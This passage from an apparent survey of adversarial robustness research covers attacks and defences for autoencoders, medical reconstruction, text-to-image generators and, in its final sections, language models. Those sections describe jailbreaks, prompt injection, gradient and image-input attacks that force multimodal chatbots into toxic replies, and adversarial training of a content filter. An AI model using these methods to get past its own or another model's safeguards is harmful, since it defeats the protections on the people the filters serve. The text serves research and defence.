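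They encouraged this by penalising total correlation, a measure of how strongly the numbers in the code depend on one another. The penalty made reconstructions less accurate, so they also built the Seatbelt-VAE, which has several layers of codes and applies the penalty to the top one. Its decoder uses every layer, so an attacker can't succeed by changing only the lowest. To test the effect on other software, they trained classifiers on the codes and then attacked the encoder:

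| Model | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 72% | 15% | 57% | 16% |
| VAE with the penalty | 69% | 46% | 49% | 26% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% | 48% | 39% |

The attack tried to imitate the code of an image from another class and didn't target the classifier directly, so a stronger attack could lower these figures.

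Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, could not confirm that the penalty consistently helps a VAE with a single layer of codes. They measured how similar the reconstructions of the original and altered images were, with 1 meaning identical. With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the penalty raised similarity from 0.36 to 0.46 on MNIST but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.42 on pictures of clothing.

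Their own defence does not change training. It corrects the altered image's code afterwards by taking random steps from it, favouring codes that explain the image well according to the decoder. Because the altered image still looks like the original, a code that explains it well should resemble the original's code. Similarity rose to 0.76 on MNIST and 0.54 on clothing.

The abstract's claim that performance on unaltered inputs does not decrease holds for reconstruction error, which improved, but not for the accuracy of a classifier applied to the corrected codes. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 76% on unaltered MNIST digits and from 100% to 42% on a version with coloured digits. Under attack, its accuracy on ordinary MNIST rose only from 5% to 19%.

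Kuzina and colleagues also designed an attack that took the correction into account, and found it much harder to make work. The history of diffusion purification is a reason for caution about this result, and they suggest trying more sophisticated adaptive attacks.

Adversarial training is another option. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) applies it to the autoencoder inside the image generator Stable Diffusion.

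### Guarantees for autoencoders

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, limit how much each half of a VAE can stretch distances. Suppose the encoder's mean code moves at most b times as far as the image does, and the reconstruction moves at most a times as far as the code. Suppose also that the encoder's standard deviations are fixed, with combined Euclidean length s. For any change of length δ, the chance that the two random reconstructions stay within a distance r of each other is at least

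1 − a² × (b² × δ² + 4 × s²) / r²

With a = b = 2, s = 0.1, r = 3 and δ = 0.5, this is about 54%. With a = b = 5, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Barrett and colleagues also derive a second bound that is tighter in some cases. Developers can choose the limits before training, and the guarantee then covers every input.

The limits a and b can't both be arbitrarily small. If a × b is less than 1, the reconstructions from two images' average codes are closer together than the images, so the VAE can't reproduce both accurately.

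Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, guard against an attacker who makes an ordinary image look improbable, which could cause many false alarms in a likelihood-based detector. They calculate the lowest and highest values that each unit can take. For example, if a unit computes 2u − 3v, and u and v both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the result must lie between −1.5 and −0.5. Carrying these ranges through the whole VAE gives a lower limit on its likelihood score, and training raises that limit. This training also lowers the likelihood of unaltered images. The method doesn't address an attacker who tries to evade a detector by making an abnormal image look probable.

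### Medical images from incomplete measurements

An autoencoder receives the whole image, so its task doesn't require it to magnify small changes. A perfect copier's output would change by exactly as much as its input. Software that reconstructs MRI images, by contrast, may have to work from incomplete data. An MRI scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail, and a shorter scan measures fewer of them. If the software has to recover 65,536 pixel values from 16,384 measurements, infinitely many images fit the data exactly.

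Many images can fit the same incomplete scan, and classical reconstruction methods select one using a fixed rule. Total-variation minimisation, for example, favours images made of flat regions with few edges. A neural network instead learns from earlier scans what the missing information usually looks like.

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, reported that tiny changes to the image or the measurements could cause severe artefacts in the output of deep learning networks for image reconstruction. They also found that a small structural change, such as a tumour, could fail to appear in the reconstruction, and that some networks produced worse images when given more measurements.

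The first two problems are opposites, since the network overreacts to meaningless changes in one and underreacts to important ones in the other. Making a network less sensitive to all changes may therefore reduce artefacts but cause it to miss tumours.

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?* They searched for the measurement errors that degraded the reconstructions most, and found that standard networks were about as robust to such errors as total-variation minimisation, a classical method. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, found that methods not trained on earlier scans were also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

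These findings are consistent with the artefacts that Antun and colleagues found, but they suggest that the weakness isn't specific to neural networks. A hospital that rejected neural networks because of the artefacts might switch to a classical method with the same weakness.

### Why accurate reconstruction can require instability

Suppose two images differ by a Euclidean distance of 1, but their measurements differ by only 0.01. This can happen when the images differ mainly in frequencies that the scanner hardly records. Suppose also that some method reconstructs both images exactly from their measurements.

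An attacker takes the first image's measurements and adds the difference of 0.01. The measurements are now exactly those of the second image, so the method returns the second image. A change of 0.01 in the input has moved the output by 1, so the method has amplified it by

1 / 0.01 = 100

The argument uses nothing about how the method works, so it applies equally to a neural network, a classical algorithm and a human expert.

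Accepting some error reduces the amplification. If each reconstruction may be wrong by up to e, the two outputs must still be at least 1 − 2e apart, and the amplification is at least (1 − 2e)/0.01. An error of 0.25 lowers the minimum to 50. With an error of 0.5, the method can return the average of the two images for both sets of measurements, so its output doesn't change at all. If one image has a small tumour and the other doesn't, the average shows the tumour at half its contrast.

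Some of the fragility therefore comes from the problem itself, and a better network would not remove it. Object recognition is different. People still recognise the panda in the altered photograph, so the photograph contains the information needed for the right answer, but the classifier fails to use it.

The limit applies only to pairs of images that the method is supposed to recover. If the second image is a pattern that never occurs in a human body, a network can ignore it and stay stable without losing accuracy on real scans. Knowledge of what real scans look like can therefore make a method both more accurate and more stable, but it can't help when both images are plausible.

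To show that the network causes the instability, a researcher has to show that it amplifies changes more than the problem requires. If the hardest plausible pair of scans requires amplification by 100 and the network amplifies some change by 1,000, a more stable method might exist. Nobody has a list of all plausible scans, so the required amount is usually unknown. Comparing a network with a classical method, as Genzel and colleagues did, is a practical substitute.

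### Networks that output a whole posterior

When two images fit the measurements almost equally well, a method can report the probability of each instead of choosing one. The probabilities of the possible answers given the data form the posterior distribution. A VAE's encoder is a network that outputs this kind of distribution over codes. Scientists also train such networks on simulations to estimate the hidden parameters behind an observation, a technique called amortised Bayesian inference.

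The correct posterior can be stable even when the best single answer is not. Suppose the two images above are equally common and the measurement error along the line between them has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the scanner records exactly the first image's measurements, that image has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. After the attacker's change of 0.01, its probability falls to 38%, so the most likely image switches even though the probabilities move by only 24 points. With a standard deviation of 0.002, the same change would move the probability from almost 100% to almost zero, which is correct because such a precise scanner can distinguish the two images.

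Networks don't necessarily achieve this stability. *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference* (Glöckler, Deistler and Macke, 2023) showed that tiny, targeted changes to the data could drastically alter a network's posterior. Simulations with parameters drawn from the altered posterior could look nothing like the data. This is a serious fault in a method meant to express uncertainty, since a user may trust a narrow posterior more than a single estimate.

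As a defence, they added a penalty on the Fisher information, which measures how fast the reported distribution changes as the data change. By the argument above, the distribution should change somewhat with the data, so too strong a penalty would make the network insensitive to real differences.

### Center smoothing

Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing, the method behind the certificate described at the start, works for any of these outputs that have a suitable distance measure. Two noisy reconstructions are almost never identical, so the vote used to certify labels would have no winner. Center smoothing instead returns the output with the smallest median distance to the others. It then runs the model on fresh noisy copies of the input to find the radius R around that output that encloses a required share of the new outputs.

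For an L2 budget equal to the noise's standard deviation σ, that share is about 84%, because a change of that length can lower a share of 84% only as far as 50%. At least half of the altered input's noisy outputs are therefore within R of the old answer. Any two of those outputs are at most 2R apart, so each has a median distance of at most 2R from the full set of outputs. The new answer has the smallest median distance, so at least half of the outputs are within 2R of it. Leaving aside sampling error and exact ties, some output must be within R of the old answer and within 2R of the new one, so the two answers are at most 3R apart.

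The guarantee needs no access to the model's weights and no assumption about its design, but it can be very loose. For example, if a model returns its input unchanged, an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can move its output by at most 0.25 without smoothing. With σ = 0.25, two noisy copies of a 784-pixel digit are typically 0.25 × √(2 × 784), or about 9.9, apart. R is therefore nearly 10 and the certified bound is nearly 30, more than 100 times the movement the attacker could cause without smoothing.

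The bound is much tighter for a model that removes noise. If an autoencoder's reconstructions of the noisy copies all lie within 0.5 of the returned one, the bound is 1.5. Larger budgets loosen the bound because R has to enclose rarer outputs. At a budget of three times σ, R must enclose 99.87% of outputs, so about one bad reconstruction in 700 is enough to enlarge the certified bound.

The limit on accurate reconstruction also applies to smoothing. Suppose smoothing certifies that a change of 0.01 in the measurements moves the reconstruction by at most 0.4. The reconstructions of the two images that are 1 apart are then at most 0.4 apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by 0.3 or more.

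## Text-to-image and image-editing models

Many different pictures can correctly match one prompt, whereas a reconstruction has a single correct version. Many text-to-image models also accept a photograph to edit or imitate, so an attacker can alter either the prompt or the pixels. An attacker who alters the prompt spoils the picture for the person who asked for it. Pixel changes more often come from artists and photographers, who alter their own work to stop a model from copying or editing it.

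Stable Diffusion and most other popular generators are latent diffusion models, which have three main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. These guide a denoiser, which removes noise step by step as described for diffusion classifiers. The denoiser works on a compressed code instead of pixels, and an autoencoder like those in the last section converts pictures into codes and back. Researchers disagree about which part causes the failures.

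### One word that removes the panda

*T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) attacked four text-to-video models using only the prompts and the finished videos. One attack replaces up to three words with near-synonyms. The other tries 64 random words at the start of the prompt and keeps the most damaging one. Changing "drinking" to "drink" in "a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris" made the panda disappear from CogVideoX's video. Putting "diffuser" in front of a prompt about a cyclist racing through a city removed both the cyclist and the bicycle.

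Li and colleagues scored the videos automatically with ViCLIP, a model that represents texts and videos as comparable vectors. The score is the similarity between the vectors of the original prompt and the video. The table includes an older attack that targets only the text encoder.

| Model | Unaltered prompt | Text-encoder attack | Synonyms | One added word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 81.1 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
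| CogVideoX | 79.8 | 77.0 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Open-Sora | 80.1 | 77.7 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | 83.0 | 82.2 | 58.8 | 61.6 |

An arbitrary edit does little harm. Deleting the first word of the prompt lowered ModelScope's score by only 2.4 points. Adding the most damaging of 8 candidate words lowered it by 11.9 points, and the most damaging of 64 lowered it by 25.1, so the damage comes mostly from searching. The search is slow, however, because HunyuanVideo can take 50 minutes to make one video at its highest quality. At that rate, testing 64 words would take more than two days.

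A second version of the attack tries to stop the motion. It measures optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. Adding one word cut ModelScope's motion score from 45.2 to 3.4 and Open-Sora's from 67.9 to 5.5.

Other methods search for failures in image generators. Li and colleagues describe SAGE, which uses a language model to write natural-sounding phrases. Adding these phrases to a prompt leads the generator away from the intended picture. Another attack uses ordinary typing errors.

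### Problems with scoring by another model

ViCLIP can be wrong about a video, and a search that keeps the lowest score also tends to pick out its mistakes. Suppose the scoring model gives an unfairly low score to 5% of good videos. In 64 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

The same problem arises if the generator occasionally makes a bad video from a good prompt. One check would be to generate 64 videos from the unaltered prompt, each with different random noise, and record the lowest score.

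The motion score is known to fall in some cases even when the object keeps moving. On CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, some of the altered prompts lowered the score by making the moving object smaller or reducing motion in the background.

As in translation, a changed output is an error only if the altered prompt still makes the same request. One attack's "synonyms" for "panda" include "ailurus", the scientific name for the red panda's genus, so a video of a red panda would be correct for the altered prompt but a poor match for the original. Another attack changed "a cow running to join a herd of its kind" to "a moo-cow lam to conjoin a herd of its kind", which few people would read as the same request.

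Michel and colleagues proposed that a successful attack on a translation model should make the output lose more meaning than the input, and the same criterion can serve as a rough check here. The one-word attack meets it. With one added word, the prompts kept a similarity of about 0.9 to the originals, a loss of about 10%, while the video scores fell by 26% to 38%. The synonym attack also meets the criterion on average, though by a smaller margin. The text-encoder attack does not, since it changed the prompts by 7% or 8% and lowered the scores by at most 4%. These percentages are not strictly comparable because the input and output measurements come from different models.

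It is also unclear who would carry out such an attack. Gilmer and colleagues raised the same objection to small perturbations in general. Li and colleagues suggest that prompts often pass through third-party software that could alter them, such as an autocomplete plug-in.

### Text encoder or denoiser

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces the failures of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to its text encoder, which comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The attack changes three characters in the prompt and adds three more at the end, searching for those that move the prompt's CLIP embedding furthest from the original. It runs the image generator only after the search has finished.

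They tested it on short prompts, made of "A photo of" plus one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, and on longer descriptions. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a prompt. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) measures how much two sets of pictures differ in the features that an image classifier extracts from them.

| Prompts | CLIP score, unaltered | CLIP score, attacked | FID, unaltered | FID, attacked |
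|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.279 | 0.149 | 18.5 | 118.9 |
| Long | 0.318 | 0.253 | 18.0 | 79.3 |

Using CLIP to judge an attack on CLIP is risky, but FID, which relies on a different network, also changed a lot. The result for short prompts is less surprising than it looks, because some ImageNet class names, such as "hen", have only three letters, and an attack that may change any three characters can erase them. A human illustrator wouldn't know what to draw from such a prompt either. Long prompts are a fairer test because they describe the subject in more words. The CLIP score fell by a fifth for long prompts, compared with almost half for short ones.

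Xia and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's weakness lies largely in CLIP, its text encoder. Their attack searches only for inputs that change CLIP's output, so its success shows that an attacker can exploit the model through CLIP. It can't show that the denoiser would withstand an attack aimed at it.

Li and colleagues nearly reached the opposite conclusion for video. The text-encoder attack in their table changed the prompts' embeddings, but the size of the change had almost no correlation with the drop in the video's score. They infer that the embeddings and the video's content are largely decoupled, so an attacker has to evaluate the video itself.

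The disagreement may come from the strength of the attacks. Li and colleagues adapted an attack designed for Stable Diffusion, but it was weak even on that model. In Xia and colleagues' tests on short prompts, the best version of this attack reduced the similarity between the encodings of the original and altered prompts to 0.60, while their own attack reduced it to 0.185. On long prompts, the older attack hardly affected the CLIP score. The two groups also mostly tested different encoders, since only one of the four video models, ModelScope, uses CLIP. Running Xia and colleagues' stronger attack against the video models' encoders would be more informative.

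Other parts of the system also affect robustness. HunyuanVideo rewrites each prompt before generating the video, and Li and colleagues credit this step for the model's resistance to added words.

### Perturbations that protect a picture

An imitator can teach a latent diffusion model a new style or subject from a handful of pictures. In one method, textual inversion, the imitator keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for an embedding for a made-up word that leads the model to produce images like the examples. The imitator can then use that word in a prompt, such as "a painting in the style of [word]".

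Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, proposed a perturbation, AdvDM, that artists can add to their paintings to prevent this. It maximises

average over t and ε of ‖ε − predicted ε‖²

where t is the noise level and ε is the noise mixed into the picture. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255. This is the same denoising error that diffusion classifiers use as a stand-in for likelihood, so raising it makes the painting look improbable under the model. The average covers too many combinations to compute exactly. AdvDM therefore draws one noise level and one noise sample at a time, moves each pixel value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the error, and repeats this 40 times. That takes about six seconds per picture.

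An encoder attack ignores the denoiser. It looks for a small change δ that maximises

‖code of (x + δ) − code of x‖

or that moves the code towards the code of a chosen target picture, like the latent attacks on autoencoders. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes both an encoder attack and an end-to-end attack in PhotoGuard, a tool meant to stop people from editing a photograph. The end-to-end version makes the whole editing process produce a bad picture, but requires gradients through many denoising steps. Glaze, which many artists use against imitation of their style, also targets the encoder.

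Liang and colleagues compared several perturbations on photographs of airplanes. For each group of five photographs, they learned a made-up word and generated new pictures from it. Good protection means a high FID and low precision, where precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals.

| Perturbation | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.19 | 0.547 |
| Made to fool an image classifier | 56.89 | 0.306 |
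| Encoder attack | 175.34 | 0.023 |
| AdvDM | 186.05 | 0.037 |

Adversarial examples for a classifier hardly changed the FID, although they lowered precision. A perturbation that fools a discriminative model therefore gives only weak protection against a generative one, at least with these two networks. AdvDM and the encoder attack did about equally well, each scoring better on one of the two measures. Liang and colleagues prefer AdvDM because the encoder attack mostly added noise to the background of the generated pictures, while AdvDM also damaged the airplanes' shape and colour.

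AdvDM's gradient passes back through the denoiser and then the encoder to reach the pixels, so the attack can exploit a fault in either. Its success therefore doesn't show that the denoiser is weak.

### Models that work directly on pixels

Some diffusion models have no autoencoder and remove noise from pixels directly. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, pointed out that earlier research on protective perturbations had attacked only latent models, and tried the same attacks on pixel models. They edited each picture with SDEdit, which adds some noise and then uses the model to remove it. The table shows the FID of the edited pictures under an attack on the denoising error.

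| Model | Works on | No perturbation | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Codes | 45 | 113 | 226 |
| DiT | Codes | 131 | 167 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, first stage | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 86 |

Adversarial perturbations ruined the edits made by latent diffusion models but had almost no effect on those made by pixel-space diffusion models. PhotoGuard's end-to-end attack also failed on the pixel-space models. Xue and Chen conclude that the encoder is the weak point and that diffusion itself is robust.

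The result for DeepFloyd's second stage is weaker evidence than the others. That stage enlarges a picture using a 64-by-64-pixel copy, which Xue and Chen left unaltered, so the model still had access to a clean but blurry version of the picture.

Several other findings suggest that the vulnerability lies in the encoder. *A Gray-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (2024) reports that attacking the encoder alone, which has 3.39% of the model's parameters, was enough to ruin the edits. *CAT* (2025) found distorted codes for protected photographs under every protection method it tested. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that, in small experiments, the attack was much less effective when it bypassed the encoder and perturbed the codes themselves. The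 perturbation changed the denoiser's intermediate layers, but the differences shrank before the output.

Xue and Chen attribute the gap to the size of the change that reaches the denoiser. An encoder can magnify a change in the pixels up to tenfold in the code. A pixel model receives the change at its original size, together with much larger random noise that it has learned to remove. Suppose SDEdit adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to pixel values between −1 and 1. A perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.06 on that scale, or one eighth of the noise. If an encoder magnified it tenfold, it would be larger than the noise.

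Training on noise is probably only part of the explanation for the pixel models' resistance. Whisper's ability to cope with random noise didn't protect it against adversarial noise, and training on noisy images didn't protect the ordinary classifier that Chen and colleagues tested.

### Testing pixel models with stronger attacks

Xue and Chen took their attacks from research on latent models, so the pixel models had not yet been tested against an attack designed for them. Diffusion purification also seemed robust before it was tested against attacks designed for it, but attackers later broke it by computing better gradients.

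*Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023), an earlier paper that Xue co-wrote, reports that direct attacks on a denoiser failed with budgets of 16, 32 and even 256. If those budgets are in brightness levels, a budget of 256 lets the attacker replace the picture with any other. An attack that fails even then is probably not searching well, so its failure is poor evidence of robustness.

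Shih, Peng and colleagues designed an attack for pixel models in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (2025). It distorts the features inside the denoiser instead of raising its final error, and they report that it spoils SDEdit edits and survives common defences. They agree on their poster that pixel models can resist pixel-level attacks, but say that perceptual changes still work. They make these changes using a separate autoencoder, which need not belong to the model under attack.

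It therefore isn't true that pixel diffusion models resist adversarial examples in general. Within a small L-infinity budget, though, ruining an edit is still plausibly much harder on a pixel model than on a latent one. Shih and colleagues' attack allows a different kind of change, so it doesn't contradict Xue and Chen's figures. The encoder is still the easiest target in a latent model, but not the only one.

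Pixel denoisers can also be vulnerable to small perturbations. The plain diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues works on pixels, and perturbations of up to 8/255 made it misclassify most images. The two results are compatible because an attacker can change a label by making the denoising error only slightly lower for a wrong label than for the right one, whereas spoiling an edit requires changing the predicted noise enough to produce a visibly bad picture.

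### When a robust model is bad news

In most research on adversarial examples, the person who perturbs the input is the adversary, and a robust model protects everyone else. With protective perturbations, an artist alters the input to protect it from an imitator who runs the model, so anything that makes the model more robust weakens the protection.

Timing also favours the imitator. An artist has to choose the perturbation before posting a picture, and can't update copies that others have already downloaded. The imitator can wait for a different model or a better way of removing the perturbation. The protection measured against today's tools is therefore an upper bound on what the artist will get, much as a classifier's accuracy under known attacks is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

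In early tests, Liang and colleagues found that JPEG compression and other standard clean-up methods only partly reversed AdvDM's effect. AdvDM also left unwanted textures in pictures from a commercial service whose model they couldn't inspect, though the effect was weaker than on models they could inspect.

Xue and Chen then showed that an imitator can use the robustness of pixel models to remove the perturbations. AdvDM at a budget of 16/255 raised the FID of edited pictures from 166 to 297. Removing the perturbations lowered it to 161, so by this measure no protection remained. They report similar success against PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze. Hönig and colleagues also concluded in 2024 that protections of this kind are unreliable.

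A developer that hardens its model against sabotage may unintentionally make it better at copying protected art. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* retrains Stable Diffusion's encoder on 100,000 images to make its latent codes more stable, and leaves the decoder unchanged. The tests cover attacks that try to corrupt the model during training and the protective perturbations of PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze. Both the attacks and the protections make small changes to pixels that cause large changes in the latent code, so an encoder that withstands one will probably withstand the other.

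Users can also perturb their own inputs to get more varied outputs from a model. In *Attack Deterministic Conditional Image Generative Models for Diverse and Controllable Generation*, Chu, Xing and colleagues (2024) perturbed the inputs of models that always give the same output for the same input, such as one that fills in the missing part of a face. Random noise hardly changed the result, but adversarial noise produced different, equally believable faces. Outputs varied more in tasks where the input constrains the result less, so filling a large gap gave more variety than sharpening a picture. The face-filling model is fragile if robustness is defined by the largest change in output, though none of its new faces is wrong.

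## Language models

The standard test for image classifiers doesn't fit attacks on chatbots, where the input and output are usually both text. A word can't be changed by a small amount, there is no short list of possible replies, and a person or another model often has to judge whether the attack worked.

Two kinds of attack are common. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a reply that the developer trained the model not to give. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

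### Searching text and searching images

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker who has the model's weights can use the gradient of the loss to find which way to move an embedding to make a chosen output more likely. But the input has to be text, so the attacker can only replace the embedding with that of another token, and the gradient describes the loss only near the original embedding.

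Gradients can mislead an attacker because tokens are discrete. Suppose a single number u represents a token, only whole numbers correspond to real tokens, and the attacker wants to minimise a loss of (u − 0.3)². At u = 0 the loss is 0.09 and its slope is −0.6. Judging by the slope, moving to u = 1 would reduce the loss a lot, but it actually raises it to 0.49. An attacker who could choose any value would follow the slope to 0.3, where the loss is zero. There are also far too many possible texts to try them all, as with unrestricted word replacements in translation.

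Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how often text attacks fail for this reason. They first tried to make chat models produce toxic phrases using two published attacks. In the easier of two settings, the stronger attack succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA, which had no explicit safety training, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with such training. These results made safety training look like a good defence.

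They then tested how well the attacks worked. Using brute force on an older model, GPT-2, they found inputs that produced a particular unlikely output, so every test had a solution. The stronger attack solved 11.1% of the tests and the weaker one 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to alter, the attacks solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Vicuna's 8% is therefore weak evidence of how many failures the model has. The attacks' weakness resembles gradient masking, but it comes from the nature of text rather than from a defence.

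Models that also accept images lack this accidental protection. They convert an image into vectors, which the language model receives much like token embeddings. Pixel values are close together, so PGD can adjust them gradually, as it does against a classifier. Carlini and colleagues attacked Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter through their image inputs and got the chosen toxic text every time. The attack only had to control the start of the reply, because a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it.

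The average change to the image had a Euclidean length of 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other models. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, but these averages differ by a factor of only three to five. The test for toxicity was also crude, since it only checked whether a listed word appeared in the reply.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also defeat safety training. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) that such an attack appeared soon afterwards. They also found that attacks on continuous inputs were still orders of magnitude faster than attacks on text.

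### Whether research is making progress

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models have made problems in adversarial machine learning less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Jailbreaks are one of their six case studies. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. Carlini and Tramèr, who broke the deep Bayes classifier and several other defences, are among the co-authors.

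A successful attack is harder to define for language models than for classifiers, because "harmful" text has no formal definition, whereas a classifier's label is right or wrong. Early studies searched replies for fixed phrases. Later ones used another language model to judge the replies, but this didn't make the definition more precise. People also struggle to judge replies, because those without expertise can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

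Jailbreaks also have no natural perturbation budget. Image attacks need one because a large enough change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, also changes the correct label. A chatbot, however, should never produce certain text, whatever the input, so any input could count as an attack. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. Some attacks still have to be excluded, because asking a model to repeat a harmful passage reveals no new weakness. Defences are hard to compare without an agreed limit.

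Automated attacks find worse failures in image classifiers than people do, but Rando and colleagues report that human experts still do better than automated methods against language models, partly because they can use tricks such as a misleading conversation over several turns. Developers therefore can't easily generate the worst cases for adversarial training, so they train against attacks they already know. Certifying robustness is also difficult, because a proof requires a precise statement of what the attacker may do and what counts as failure.

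Robustness is also hard to evaluate in language models. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a fair test must also measure usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the one judging them can score nearly perfectly while missing whatever the judge misses. Because companies update commercial models without notice, other researchers often can't repeat a test.

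Rando and colleagues argue that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard even to define what a chatbot must never reveal. This is their reply to the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than classification errors, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs while a classifier has to give the right answer for every image. They also accept that newer models may be harder to attack in general, but argue that this shows progress against average attacks and very little against the worst ones.

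Their argument is weaker for prompt injection, as they partly acknowledge, because it is often easy to check whether an attack succeeded, for example whether the assistant sent a forbidden email.

Researchers can also measure jailbreaks without limiting the input if they limit the attacker's effort instead. They can measure the time, attempts or computation needed to cause a failure, and a defence that increases these amounts is a measurable improvement. However, effort depends on the attacker's skill, and copying an attack may take seconds even if finding it took a week, so effort is a less stable measure than a perturbation budget.

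### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler and colleagues measured effort in this way when they tested Redwood Research's injury filter. A language model trained on fan fiction took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. The filter, a discriminative classifier with 304 million parameters, scored the new sentence. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. The system could therefore work even if the generator often described injuries, provided that the classifier caught them.

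The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. They then improved it in three rounds of adversarial training, replacing some of the original examples each time:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to get injuries past the classifier.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased successful examples, which produced 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote existing examples with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

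They used a very strict threshold and rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This discarded about a quarter of harmless sentences, but people comparing the filtered and unfiltered stories preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, so quality hardly suffered.

The final test used 100,033 ordinary examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The classifier missed two injuries before adversarial training and two after it. About one in 41 unfiltered examples contained an injury, compared with about one in 37,000 of those the final classifier accepted. Because the classifier missed only two, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

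Adversarial training had no visible effect on ordinary text and showed a benefit only when contractors tried to make the classifier fail. The average time per failure with the word-swap tool doubled. The table also gives the times without the tool and the 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
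| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

At these rates, a contractor using the tool for eight hours would find about 18 failures instead of 37. Even with this improvement, the model is far from reliable enough for the situation the researchers had in mind, where a single failure would be catastrophic.

The remaining failures seemed milder. In a sample of ten failures for each classifier, the worst before adversarial training revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst afterwards only implied that someone's father had died. This is weak evidence because a single researcher rated the samples. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more serious failures than the contractors did, so the times in the table depend on who was attacking.

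The full system may be harder to fool than these times suggest. The contractors' tool accepted an injurious sentence if its score was below 5%, a threshold nearly 30 times higher than the one chosen for the filter. The contractors could also write the sentence themselves, whereas an attacker using the finished system would have to get the generator to write it.

### Model size

Larger language models do better on most tasks, so they might also be harder to fool. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this on models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Their attacks added a short string of tokens to the input. They counted only inputs the model had handled correctly before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes didn't make it look less robust.

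Without adversarial training, the effect of model size on robustness depended on the task. When models judged whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest model but less than 20% of the time on one with 12 billion parameters. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger models were no more robust when judging which of two words was longer.

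Adversarial training helped much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the added string slightly forward from the end of the input. No model was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning, so even the largest model's defence depended on the attack's position.

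Howe and colleagues also compared the computation used for attack and defence. For every model size they studied, doubling the computation used for adversarial training increased the computation an attacker needed, but less than doubled it. If the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the developer's, for example, the developer would need 100 times as much computation to raise the attacker's tenfold. This favours the attacker in the long run if the model stays the same size. Larger models moved the balance towards the developer, and if that trend continued, attacks would eventually need more computation than defence. Nobody has tested models large enough to know whether the trend continues that far.

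Most of these results concern discriminative classifiers, even though the researchers started from language models. They replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, because this makes success easy to measure. The study included just one generative task, refusing harmful requests. Larger models did better on it, but they had already received safety training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

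### Longer reasoning

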